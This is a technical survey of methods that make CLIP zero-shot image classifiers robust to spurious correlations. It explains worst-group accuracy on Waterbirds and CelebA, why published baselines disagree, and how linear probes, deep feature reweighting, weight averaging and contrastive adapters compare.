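# Spurious-correlation and group-robustness methods for CLIP zero-shot classifiers

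## How CLIP classifies without training, and how worst-group accuracy is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for text. Matching pictures and captions have similar embeddings, so anyone can sort pictures into categories by typing the categories' names, without labelled examples of the task. People now also use the name loosely for other models of the same design.

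Classifiers of this kind often do well on average but badly on one kind of image. The standard example is a waterbird standing in a forest, which a model will misclassify if it relies on the water that appears behind most waterbirds. A spurious feature is one that occurs with a class in some data but does not define it, and its statistical link with the class is a spurious correlation. Group robustness means performing well on every subset of the data, including those where the link fails. Researchers have tried many ways to make CLIP group-robust. Some train a small classifier or network on top of the embeddings, some retrain the encoders, and others reword the class names or remove directions from the embeddings without any training. Most measure success by accuracy on the subset where the model does worst, and two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, appear throughout the literature.

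### From captions to a classifier

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million image–text pairs from the internet and trained both encoders from scratch to match each image in a batch of N pairs with its text. The encoders map images and texts into a shared space and scale every embedding to length one, so the dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding is their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. These similarities form an N × N table, with images as rows, texts as columns and the true pairs on the diagonal. The training loss averages two classification losses, one for picking the right text for each image and one for picking the right image for each text. Minimising it raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. They used batches of 32,768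 pairs, so each step compared every image with 32,767 wrong texts.

This loss does not distinguish the object a caption names from the background that usually surrounds it. If captions about ducks mostly accompany pictures of ponds, a pond is good evidence for a duck caption, and using that evidence lowers the loss. Finding out which of these shortcuts CLIP learned from web data requires experiments, and results on Waterbirds and CelebA may not be enough.

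Zero-shot classification reuses the matching ability on a new list of captions:

1. Write a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and run each through the text encoder to get a vector v_c.
2. Run the image through the image encoder to get a vector u.
3. Divide every vector by its own length, giving v̂_c and û.
4. Take the cosine similarity û · v̂_c for each class c.
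5. Pick the class with the largest similarity.

A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(c | image) = exp(û · v̂_c / τ) / Σ_k exp(û · v̂_k / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, a constant that sets how sharply the probabilities respond to small differences in similarity. It does not affect which class is predicted. CLIP's usual value is 0.01. Dividing similarities of 0.25 for "waterbird" and 0.23 for "landbird" by 0.01 gives values that differ by 2, so the waterbird class gets a probability of 88%.

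The class prompts do the work that weights do in an ordinary linear classifier. Put the normalised class embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix Ŵ, and the scores for an image are Ŵᵀû, which is exactly what a linear classifier without a bias term computes. A conventional one learns its columns from labelled images. Here the text encoder writes them from words, and Radford and colleagues accordingly describe it as a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another. With only two classes, the rule comes down to one direction in the embedding space. The classifier answers "waterbird" whenever

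û · (v̂_waterbird − v̂_landbird) > 0

If that difference vector points partly towards watery scenery, a lake behind a landbird pushes the image's score towards waterbird. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, found this kind of bias by comparing class prompts with prompts that describe only a background. The waterbird weights had a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the water direction and 0.65 with the land direction, while the landbird weights had similarities of 0.66 and 0.75. These similarities are between text embeddings, so they are evidence of bias in the weights but don't measure how many images it misclassifies.

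The classifier's weights are computed from text, so the wording of that text affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird), and the web captions CLIP was trained on are rarely one word long. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy by replacing the bare name with "A photo of a {label}.", and a further 3.5 points by averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded prompts. Both gains are in average accuracy, and a change of wording can affect accuracy on a single subset much more.

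### Groups, worst-group accuracy and the gap

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set up the framework that later work on CLIP took over. Every image has a class y and a value a of the spurious feature, and a group g is a pair (y, a). Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Write A_g for the share of images in group g that the classifier gets right, and w_g for a set of weights that add up to one. Then

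worst-group accuracy = min over g of A_g

average accuracy = Σ_g w_g A_g

gap = average accuracy − worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy for any mixture of the same groups. If the classifier is deployed where the groups occur in unknown proportions, its accuracy there is a weighted average of the A_g, which cannot fall below the smallest A_g. The bound does not apply to groups that nobody defined or to images unlike those in the test set.

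Worst-group accuracy is measured separately because a model with high average accuracy can still do poorly on one group. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, using empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises the average error, until it fitted nearly every training image. It scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA.

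A network trained on a benchmark learns its shortcut from that benchmark's imbalanced training images, which a zero-shot classifier has never seen. So it was not obvious that CLIP would fail on the same groups. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested eleven pretrained models, including CLIP, on nine benchmarks and found gaps of up to 80.7 points. These models' failures must come from pre-training or the prompts.

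### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds is a composite. Sagawa and colleagues took bird photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, cut each bird out along a ready-made outline, and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of landscape and interior photographs. Seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, puffins and mallards count as waterbirds, and every other species is a landbird. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes; the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set 95% of the birds of each class sit on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without labels, lists the resulting counts:

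| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 |

Sagawa and colleagues deliberately made the two halves of the table very different. Within each class, they split the validation and test images evenly between backgrounds. A measured accuracy of 37% would have a standard error of about 6.5 points with 56 test images, but about 1.9 points with 642. The even split also means that the test set does not resemble the training set. A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and exactly half of the test images, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

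Reported counts vary slightly. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), which still uses both benchmarks, gives 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water. The total and the two small groups are unchanged, so twelve training images seem to have a different class label in that copy. This cannot affect zero-shot scores because zero-shot classification doesn't use the training images.

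CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities' faces, labeled with dozens of attributes. The benchmark task is to classify whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tabulate the 162,770 training images: 22,880 blond women, 1,387 blond men, 71,629 women who are not blond and 66,874 men who are not. So 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond.

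Unlike in Waterbirds, where the more likely class changes with the background, "not blond" is the more likely class for both genders in CelebA. Guessing from gender alone can therefore do no better than calling nobody blond, which is right 85.1% of the time. Gender helps a classifier only in combination with visual evidence about the hair, and blond men are usually the group with the lowest accuracy. Several papers call the other class "dark hair", which can mislead anyone writing prompts, because the class includes all hair that the annotators did not mark as blond.

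### Why published baselines disagree

Published results for plain CLIP on these datasets conflict. Zhang and Ré report zero-shot results for two of CLIP's image encoders, a ResNet-50 and the much larger Vision Transformer ViT-L/14, and so do Chuang and colleagues. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and encoder | Zhang and Ré | Chuang and colleagues |
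|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6 / 92.2 | 39.6 / 77.3 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 45.3 / 84.4 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 75.9 / 82.3 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1 / 71.9 | 72.8 / 87.6 |

The differences affect whether a larger encoder appears to help or hurt. In Zhang and Ré's Waterbirds results, the larger encoder's worst-group accuracy is eleven points lower than the smaller one's, while in Chuang and colleagues' results it is almost six points higher.

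Part of the trouble lies in the weights w_g. Since the Waterbirds test set has artificial proportions, Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy of each test group and then average these with the proportions of the training set. Later papers have kept up the practice, among them *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022). Anyone who simply counts correct answers over the test images is using the test proportions instead. Take an invented classifier with these group accuracies:

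| Group | Accuracy | Training weight | Test weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 60% | 3.8% | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 37% | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 90% | 22.0% | 11.1% |

Its average accuracy is 94.8% with the training weights and 76.0% with the test weights. Its worst-group accuracy is 37% in both cases, so the same predictions give a gap of 57.8 points with the training weights and 39.0 points with the test weights.

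These accuracy figures can differ just as much in real results. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), one ERM classifier on CelebA has an average accuracy of 95.33% when groups are weighted by their training proportions, 81.18% when all four groups count equally, and 44.89% on its worst group.

Zhang and Ré appear to have weighted their average accuracy by each group's share of the training set, not the test set. They report 7.9% worst-group and 93.5% average accuracy for a linear classifier trained on ResNet-50 embeddings of Waterbirds. The smallest test groups each make up 11.1% of the test set, so with test weights the average could be at most 89.8%, even if the classifier were perfect outside its worst group. With training weights, 93.5% is unremarkable. Their zero-shot ResNet-50 figures do not quite rule out test weights, but test weights would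 require about 99% accuracy across the other three groups together, which is hard to believe of an untrained classifier. Chuang and colleagues' zero-shot averages fit either convention.

If Chuang and colleagues counted test images directly, that would explain the ResNet-50 row for Waterbirds. Group accuracies of 98, 67, 38 and 80%, in the order of the table above, average 92.1% with training weights and 77.3% with test weights, so a single set of predictions can nearly reproduce both published figures. The ResNet-50 row for CelebA is consistent with this explanation. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that Waterbirds is the only one of four common benchmarks whose group proportions shift between splits. The choice between training and test weights should hardly matter on CelebA, where the two papers agree to within two points.

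Differences in averaging cannot explain the gap between the two worst-group accuracies for ViT-L/14, 25.7% and 45.3%, because worst-group accuracy does not use weights. The two classifiers must have given different answers on at least 126 test images. Prompt wording is the most obvious possible explanation, because it can have an effect this large. When Zhang and Ré added the background to the prompts, as in "a waterbird on a land background", the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 36.6% to 55.9%. With ViT-L/14 it rose only from 25.7% to 27.4%. On CelebA, the equivalent change lowered the ResNet-50's score by about three points and raised the ViT-L/14's by ten.

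But the appendices of both papers give the same Waterbirds template for CLIP, "This is a picture of a" followed by "landbird" or "waterbird". Zhang and Ré also say that they tried several templates and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which should have raised their figure, yet theirs is the lower one. This selection also means that their zero-shot baseline relies on some labels, since it requires validation images with known groups. The two teams' software is related too, as Chuang and colleagues describe the classification code in their method's repository as mainly inspired by Zhang and Ré's. The discrepancy could come from differences in image preprocessing, in the copy of the dataset, or in a template that Zhang and Ré varied by encoder without listing it, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell which.

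Prompt wording could still explain the CelebA result with ViT-L/14. Zhang and Ré list only the blond prompt, "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair.", but the result must also depend on the prompt they compared it with, which might describe dark hair, hair that is not blond or something else.

A method's gain should be measured against the baseline in the same paper, run with the same code. Even within one paper, comparisons need care. The main results table in Chuang and colleagues copies the rows for trained methods from Zhang and Ré and adds new zero-shot rows, so its averages and gaps may mix two averaging conventions. On Waterbirds with the ResNet-50, their own method has a gap of 4.7 points, slightly smaller than the best trained method's 5.7. Worst-group accuracy, which doesn't depend on the averaging convention, reverses the order, with 74.0% for their method and 83.7% for the trained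 one.

### Two measures of social bias

CelebA's spurious feature is gender, so it is closely related to research on social bias in CLIP. That research mostly uses measures other than worst-group accuracy.

MaxSkew@k applies to image search. Someone types a query, the model ranks all images by their similarity to it, and the measure looks at who appears among the top k. Let r_a be the share of those k images that show demographic group a, and let there be m groups. Then

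MaxSkew@k = max over a of log( r_a / (1/m) )

The logarithm is natural. The measure is zero when every group has an equal share and log m when a single group fills all k places. Chuang and colleagues ran ten queries of the form "a photo of a [concept] person", with words like "smart", "evil" and "friendly", on FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled by gender, race and age. Unmodified CLIP had an average gender MaxSkew@1000 of 0.206. With two genders, a value of 0.206 means that one gender has a share of 0.5 × e^0.206, or about 614 of the top 1,000 images.

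The measure does not show which gender is over-represented, and that can differ from query to query. It also compares the results with an equal share for each gender, not with the make-up of the collection, so if 53% of the stored photographs were of men, a search that ignored gender would still score about 0.06. Values for gender and race are not directly comparable, because the maximum possible score rises with the number of groups.

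Equal opportunity difference applies to classifiers. The true positive rate of a demographic group is the share of its real positives that the classifier finds, and the measure subtracts one group's rate from the other's:

equal opportunity difference = TPR_women − TPR_men

Suppose a blond-hair classifier recognises 90 of 100 blond women and 70 of 100 blond men. The difference is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, or 20 points. Some papers report only the absolute value. The calculation excludes people without blond hair, so a classifier that called everyone blond would have a perfect score of zero. The two rates are also the CelebA group accuracies for blond women and blond men, but both can be low even when the difference between them is small.

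## Linear probes and last-layer retraining on frozen CLIP embeddings

A linear probe learns a classifier's weights from labelled images rather than taking them from the text encoder. CLIP stays frozen, and ERM fits a matrix W so that the scores Wᵀu, computed from each image embedding u, predict the training labels. Training a probe takes little compute because the encoder has to process each image only once. Probes usually raise average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy can be far lower than that of the zero-shot classifier.

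### Why training can hurt the worst group

The table shows Zhang and Ré's results as percentages, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. Living-17 is a set of ImageNet animal photographs whose groups are subclasses, such as gibbons and gorillas in the ape class.

| Dataset and encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6 / 92.2 | 7.9 / 93.5 |
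| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 65.9 / 97.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 11.9 / 94.7 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1 / 71.9 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 |
| Living-17, ViT-L/14 | 4.0 / 86.6 | 84.0 / 98.6 |

A linear probe can learn from CelebA's training labels that few of the men are blond, which a prompt about blond hair doesn't convey. It can then use gender to predict hair color, because gender is easy to read from the embeddings. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained a logistic regression to recover the spurious feature from the embeddings of CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999 for gender on CelebA and 0.976 for background on Waterbirds. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so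 guessing scores 0.5.) Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's training images, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of those in Waterbirds, so a probe could misclassify all of them and lose only about one percentage point of average training accuracy.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* adds a geometric reason. When a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly and regularisation is weak, logistic regression approaches the max-margin classifier, the shortest weight vector w that puts every training point on the correct side by a fixed margin. Let λ_k be the variance of the embeddings along their k-th principal direction, and let v_k be the typical size of that direction's contribution to the score. Then

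‖w‖² = Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

A contribution of a given size therefore requires a quarter as much squared weight along a direction with variance 4 as along one with variance 1. If spurious features tend to lie along high-variance directions, as the paper assumes from earlier work, the shortest weight vector will rely on them more heavily. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the embeddings so that every direction has variance 1, and it requires no group labels. The paper reports better robustness on standard benchmarks, both for plain probes and for some existing methods. Whitening can inflate directions that contain only noise, so the covariance estimate needs smoothing when there are many dimensions and few images.

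The Living-17 result fits this explanation. Zhang and Ré list its groups as nearly equal in size, from 1,009 to 1,076 images, so the probe could not gain accuracy on large groups by losing it on a small one. (They also write that they added only 5% of the images from some subclasses, which is hard to reconcile with those sizes.) Imbalance alone doesn't seem enough to cause harm. On CIFAR-10.02, which merges two collections of small photographs, the smallest group has 431 images and the largest 4,039, yet the ResNet-50 probe raised worst-group accuracy from 39.1% to 51.3%. Every class there has images from both collections, so the collection is of little use for predicting the class.

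In *FairerCLIP*, Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) reran the probes and got similar results. The ResNet-50 probe scored 13.2% on Waterbirds and 13.1% on CelebA, and the ViT-L/14 probe scored 65.4% and 30.4%. They also found that the ResNet-50's embeddings contain less information about the target classes, which may be why its probe relies on the background.

Zero-shot baselines vary more between papers than probe results do. For zero-shot ViT-L/14 on CelebA, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 27.0%, while Zhang and Ré report 62.1%. The probe's 28.3% is well below the second figure but slightly above the first. With the ResNet-50, the probe does worse than every zero-shot baseline in these papers, on both datasets.

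### Deep feature reweighting

A classifier that fails on waterbirds in forests may still have good bird features but give them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this idea on ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. A network trained without minority images scored 38.4% and 94.0% on the same two tests. Training on grey backgrounds gave 95.5% on the grey test images, so the other two networks had learned to recognise birds almost as well as they could have.

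They also ran a second experiment in which each image had a simple digit in its top half and a harder picture below, and the lower picture determined the class. Even when the digit predicted the class perfectly in training and the network scored 0% on the worst group, they could often recover the lower picture's class from the network's features. This worked when the lower pictures were digits or clothing, but not well when they were photographs of cars and trucks, which were much more complex than the digits above them.

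Their remedy is deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train a network on the whole training set with ERM.
2. Take held-out images with known groups. Keep all images of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from every other group.
3. Discard the network's last layer and fit a new one to the frozen features of this balanced set. The fit is a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, which drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
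4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

The background no longer predicts the class in the balanced set, so using it doesn't lower the loss. With ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group has the highest loss. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it needs a group label for every training image.

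Retraining the last layer cannot restore information that the network has already discarded. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes lose important attributes in their later layers. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

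With CLIP, pre-training on web data replaces step 1, and DFR becomes a linear probe on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the network's own training images for step 2 gave worse results than using held-out images. That should matter less for CLIP, whose encoder was not trained on the benchmark's labels. But their evidence that the right features are present comes from networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, unlike CLIP's encoder.

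### DFR on CLIP with guessed groups

The best-known DFR results on CLIP come from Zhang and Ré, who trained DFR without true group labels. They guessed the groups by splitting each class into images that CLIP classified correctly and images it got wrong. They then balanced these groups either by subsampling, which discards images from the larger groups, or by upsampling, which repeats images from the smaller ones.

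With the ResNet-50, the subsampled version reached 63.9% on Waterbirds and 76.9% on CelebA, and the upsampled version reached 51.3% and 89.6%. With ViT-L/14, subsampling gave 51.9% on Waterbirds, 14 points below the ordinary probe's 65.9%, which upsampling only matched. Dehdashtian and colleagues reran both versions, and for each dataset and encoder the same version came out ahead as before. They list these results under methods with labels, meaning class labels. The background and gender labels used for training were again CLIP's own predictions.

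The group labels behind these scores were poor guesses, so the scores don't measure how well DFR works on CLIP with correct groups. Zhu and colleagues checked how well the ResNet-50's zero-shot mistakes identify the worst group in the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land. The mistakes included 26 of the group's 56 images (46.4%), but those 26 were only 15.6% of the roughly 167 misclassified images. Balancing such a set therefore mostly adds weight to images outside the worst group.

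Zhang and Ré explain in an appendix how they obtained their "zero-shot predictions" for Waterbirds and CelebA. They compressed the image embeddings, grouped them into two clusters with K-means, and used each image's cluster as its predicted class, instead of using class prompts. They chose this procedure because it gave better worst-group accuracy on validation data. Zhu and colleagues' figures may therefore not describe the exact groups behind these DFR results.

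### DFR on CLIP with true groups

Zhu and colleagues report DFR with true group labels for the training images. With the ResNet-50, it scored 73.2% on Waterbirds and 80.0% on CelebA; with ViT-L/14, it scored 89.7% and 85.6%. Correct group labels appear to help most with ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, where the better of Zhang and Ré's guessed-group versions had reached 65.9%.

On CelebA with the ResNet-50, the order is reversed, with 80.0% for true groups and 89.6% for guessed ones. Better labels should not make a linear classifier worse, so the two implementations must differ in some other way that affects the result. They may use different amounts of data. If DFR balances the Waterbirds training set by discarding images, only 224 remain, 56 per group, to fit weights for 1,024-dimensional embeddings.

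Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports this. They trained a linear classifier on the same ResNet-50 embeddings with true group labels, but kept all the training images and corrected for group size in the loss. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.8% on Waterbirds and 91.5% on CelebA. So even the smaller encoder's embeddings contain enough information to classify most of the worst group correctly, and a linear classifier can use them to exceed DFR's 73.2%.

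Octadion and colleagues tested five ways of fitting the last layer on frozen ViT-B/32 embeddings. DFR had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (83.8%), and Group DRO, applied to the last layer alone, had the best on CelebA (90.5%). These results are only loosely comparable with those of other papers, because Octadion and colleagues measured accuracy on a pooled evaluation set and their DFR result for an ImageNet ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, 81.2%, is well below the original 92.9%.

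A prediction set is a list of labels, here meant to include the correct one 90% of the time. On Waterbirds, sets built from an ordinary CLIP probe with one confidence threshold included the correct label for only 51% of images in the worst group. Using a separate threshold for each group raised this to 85% without retraining, about the same as DFR achieved with a single threshold. Group labels can therefore be as useful for setting thresholds as for training when the aim is reliable uncertainty estimates rather than a single best guess.

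### Mixing the probe with the zero-shot classifier

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2021, averages a trained model with the zero-shot one. In its linear form, the weights are

W = (1 − α) W_zero-shot + α W_probe

where α lies between 0 and 1. Averaging the weights of two linear classifiers is the same as averaging their scores.

Zhang and Ré tried values of α in steps of 0.1. With the ResNet-50, WiSE-FT reached a worst-group accuracy of 49.8% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, better than either the zero-shot classifier or the linear probe alone on both datasets. On CelebA, the zero-shot classifier scores 74.0% and the probe 11.9%, but they make opposite mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels part of both errors. The zero-shot classifier is right on 81.9% of images overall and on at least 74.0% of every group. Since about 85% of the people are not blond, it must label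 between 17% and 21% of those people blond. The probe labels too few people blond and misses most of the blond men.

Combining the zero-shot classifier with the probe helps less when one of them is better for every group. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, WiSE-FT has the same accuracies as the probe, 65.9% and 97.6%, which suggests that the search selected α = 1 and gave the zero-shot classifier no weight.

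### Retraining with fewer group labels

Several later methods try to get DFR's benefit without labelling groups. In 2023 LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on held-out data balanced only by class, and worst-group accuracy still rose, which they called a "free lunch". *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* tested explanations for this on ImageNet ResNet-50s and language models, and concluded that most of the gain comes from indirectly balancing the groups. On CelebA, for example, blond men are 0.9% of the training images but 5.7% of the blond class, so weighting both classes equally raises their share to 2.9%. When the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data, retraining brought no clear gain.

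In 2024 LaBonte and colleagues found that balancing classes by discarding images from the larger class can sharply lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while repeating or upweighting the smaller class can do so on CelebA. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* attributes these drops to instability in training the whole network. Refitting a linear layer on fixed features avoids the problem, so probes on frozen CLIP embeddings should avoid it too.

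Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives more weight to held-out images that the first classifier finds difficult:

weight of image i ∝ β_y · exp(−γ p_i)

Here p_i is the probability that the first classifier gave to the correct class, β_y is one divided by the number of held-out images in that class, and γ sets how strongly the weights favor images with low p_i. With γ = 5, an image with p_i = 0.1 gets about 55 times the weight of one from the same class with p_i = 0.9. With γ = 0, AFR only balances the classes.

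AFR performs worse on CLIP than on networks trained for the task. With CLIP's ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues report 48.4% on Waterbirds and 53.4% on CelebA, below the zero-shot baselines they report of 54.2% and 55.0%. Octadion and colleagues list AFR's published figures for an ImageNet ResNet-50 as 90.4% and 82.0%.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), uses CLIP's text encoder to make better guesses about the groups. It starts by removing the class information from the image embeddings. If the rows of Z are the embeddings of the class prompts, multiplying an image embedding by

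Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

removes everything that lies along those prompts. A classifier trained on what is left has to depend more on the background, so its mistakes are a better guide to the minority groups. They included 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, in a set of about 100 images.

PPA then trains a linear classifier to predict four guessed groups, one for each combination of class and right or wrong answer. During training it adds τ ln β_g to the score of each group, where β_g is the group's share of the data and τ is a constant near 1. This offset accounts for how common each group is, so the weights can mainly reflect evidence in the image. At test time PPA drops the offset and sums the group weight vectors within each class, which leaves an ordinary linear classifier.

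Zhu and colleagues present this sum as the optimal rule for minimising the average of the group error rates. The optimal rule actually adds the exponentials of the corrected scores, whereas PPA adds the scores themselves, so PPA's rule is an approximation. With the ResNet-50, PPA reached 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA, within three points of the same classifier trained on true groups. The CelebA score fell to 70.0% without the projection and to 29.4% without the size correction.

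*HSFM* (2026) edits the training embeddings, rather than reweighting them, so that a linear classifier trained on them does better on difficult images. It also improved worst-group accuracy with CLIP's image encoder. When an image generator turned the edited embeddings back into pictures, waterbirds on water had become waterbirds on land.

### Group labels for choosing settings

All the methods in the next table used true group labels at some point. Zhang and Ré, and Zhu and colleagues, chose settings such as when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups. These settings include α for WiSE-FT and the way of guessing groups for guessed-group DFR. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the first four rows from Zhang and Ré and the rest from Zhu and colleagues.

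| Method | Groups used in training | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | 7.9 | 65.9 | 11.9 | 28.3 |
| WiSE-FT | None | 49.8 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 80.0 |
| DFR, subsampled | Guessed | 63.9 | 51.9 | 76.9 | 76.3 |
| DFR, upsampled | Guessed | 51.3 | 65.9 | 89.6 | 83.7 |
| AFR | None | 48.4 | 73.4 | 53.4 | 70.0 |
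| PPA | Guessed | 84.3 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 |
| DFR | True | 73.2 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| Group DRO | True | 75.1 | 90.8 | 84.1 | 88.3 |

Kirichenko and colleagues noted in 2022 that virtually all methods in this literature tune their settings on group-labelled data, and argued that anyone who has such data should also train on it. The original DFR trains on the validation images and needs true group labels only for them. A method described as needing no group labels for training should therefore be compared with DFR fitted to the validation set, since both require the same labels. Zhang and Ré's comparison does not include this baseline. Unlike most of these methods, whitening needs no group labels for either training or validation.

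The benchmarks also make choosing settings easier than it would be in practice, where a biased training set usually comes with an equally biased validation set, not an evenly split one like that of Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested DFR, Group DRO and other methods with biased validation sets, though not on CLIP. They found that the validation data had too few minority images to choose settings reliably. They also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering explanations of the model's decisions, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority groups very small.

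## Contrastive adapters

An adapter is a small network that transforms CLIP's frozen image embeddings before the classifier compares them with the class prompts. It keeps the prompt embeddings as the classifier's weights, which a linear probe would replace with learned ones. Zhang and Ré found that an adapter trained in the ordinary way can be less accurate on the worst group than zero-shot CLIP. To address this, they proposed the contrastive adapter, which adds a loss that compares images with each other as well as with the prompts.

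### Ordinary adapters

For an image embedding u with D numbers, the adapter computes

f(u) = W₂ᵀ σ(W₁ᵀ u)

The matrix W₁ compresses the embedding to H numbers, σ replaces negative values with zero, and W₂ expands the result back to D numbers. Zhang and Ré used H = 128 for most datasets, while D is 1,024 for the ResNet-50 and 768 for ViT-L/14. They added batch normalisation between the layers, which rescales each hidden value using its mean and spread over a training batch. Dividing f(u) by its length gives z(u), which replaces û in the zero-shot rule. The class prompts and the temperature of 0.01 stay the same.

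An ERM adapter learns W₁ and W₂ by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The table compares it with the contrastive adapter, listing worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, both in per cent.

| Dataset and encoder | Zero-shot | ERM adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 36.6 / 92.2 | 60.8 / 96.0 | 83.7 / 89.4 |
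| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 78.4 / 97.8 | 86.9 / 96.2 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 90.0 / 90.7 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 62.1 / 71.9 | 36.7 / 94.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |

The ERM adapter has higher worst-group accuracy than the linear probe in all four rows. On CelebA it is still far below the zero-shot classifier, for much the same reason as the probe. Blond men are so rare that errors on them add little to the training loss.

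The reported effect of a plain adapter on CelebA varies between papers. Dehdashtian and colleagues got 41.9% with ResNet-50 and 40.0% with ViT-L/14. Zhu and colleagues, who trained separate adapters for the image and text embeddings, got 60.6% and 54.4%. Their zero-shot baselines were 55.0% and 27.0%, so the plain adapter helped in their experiments.

### Why cross-entropy can leave groups apart

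Zhang and Ré trace poor worst-group accuracy to the layout of the embedding space. If CLIP classifies most waterbirds correctly but fails on those in forests, the images with forest backgrounds must lie further from the waterbird prompt than other waterbird images do. Zhang and Ré suspected that the groups also lie far from each other, so they measured the average cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between images of the same class in different groups. CLIP encoders with higher similarity tended to have higher worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, ERM adapters sometimes failed to bring the groups closer, and their worst-group accuracy was poor. This correlation across models doesn't establish that distance causes the errors.

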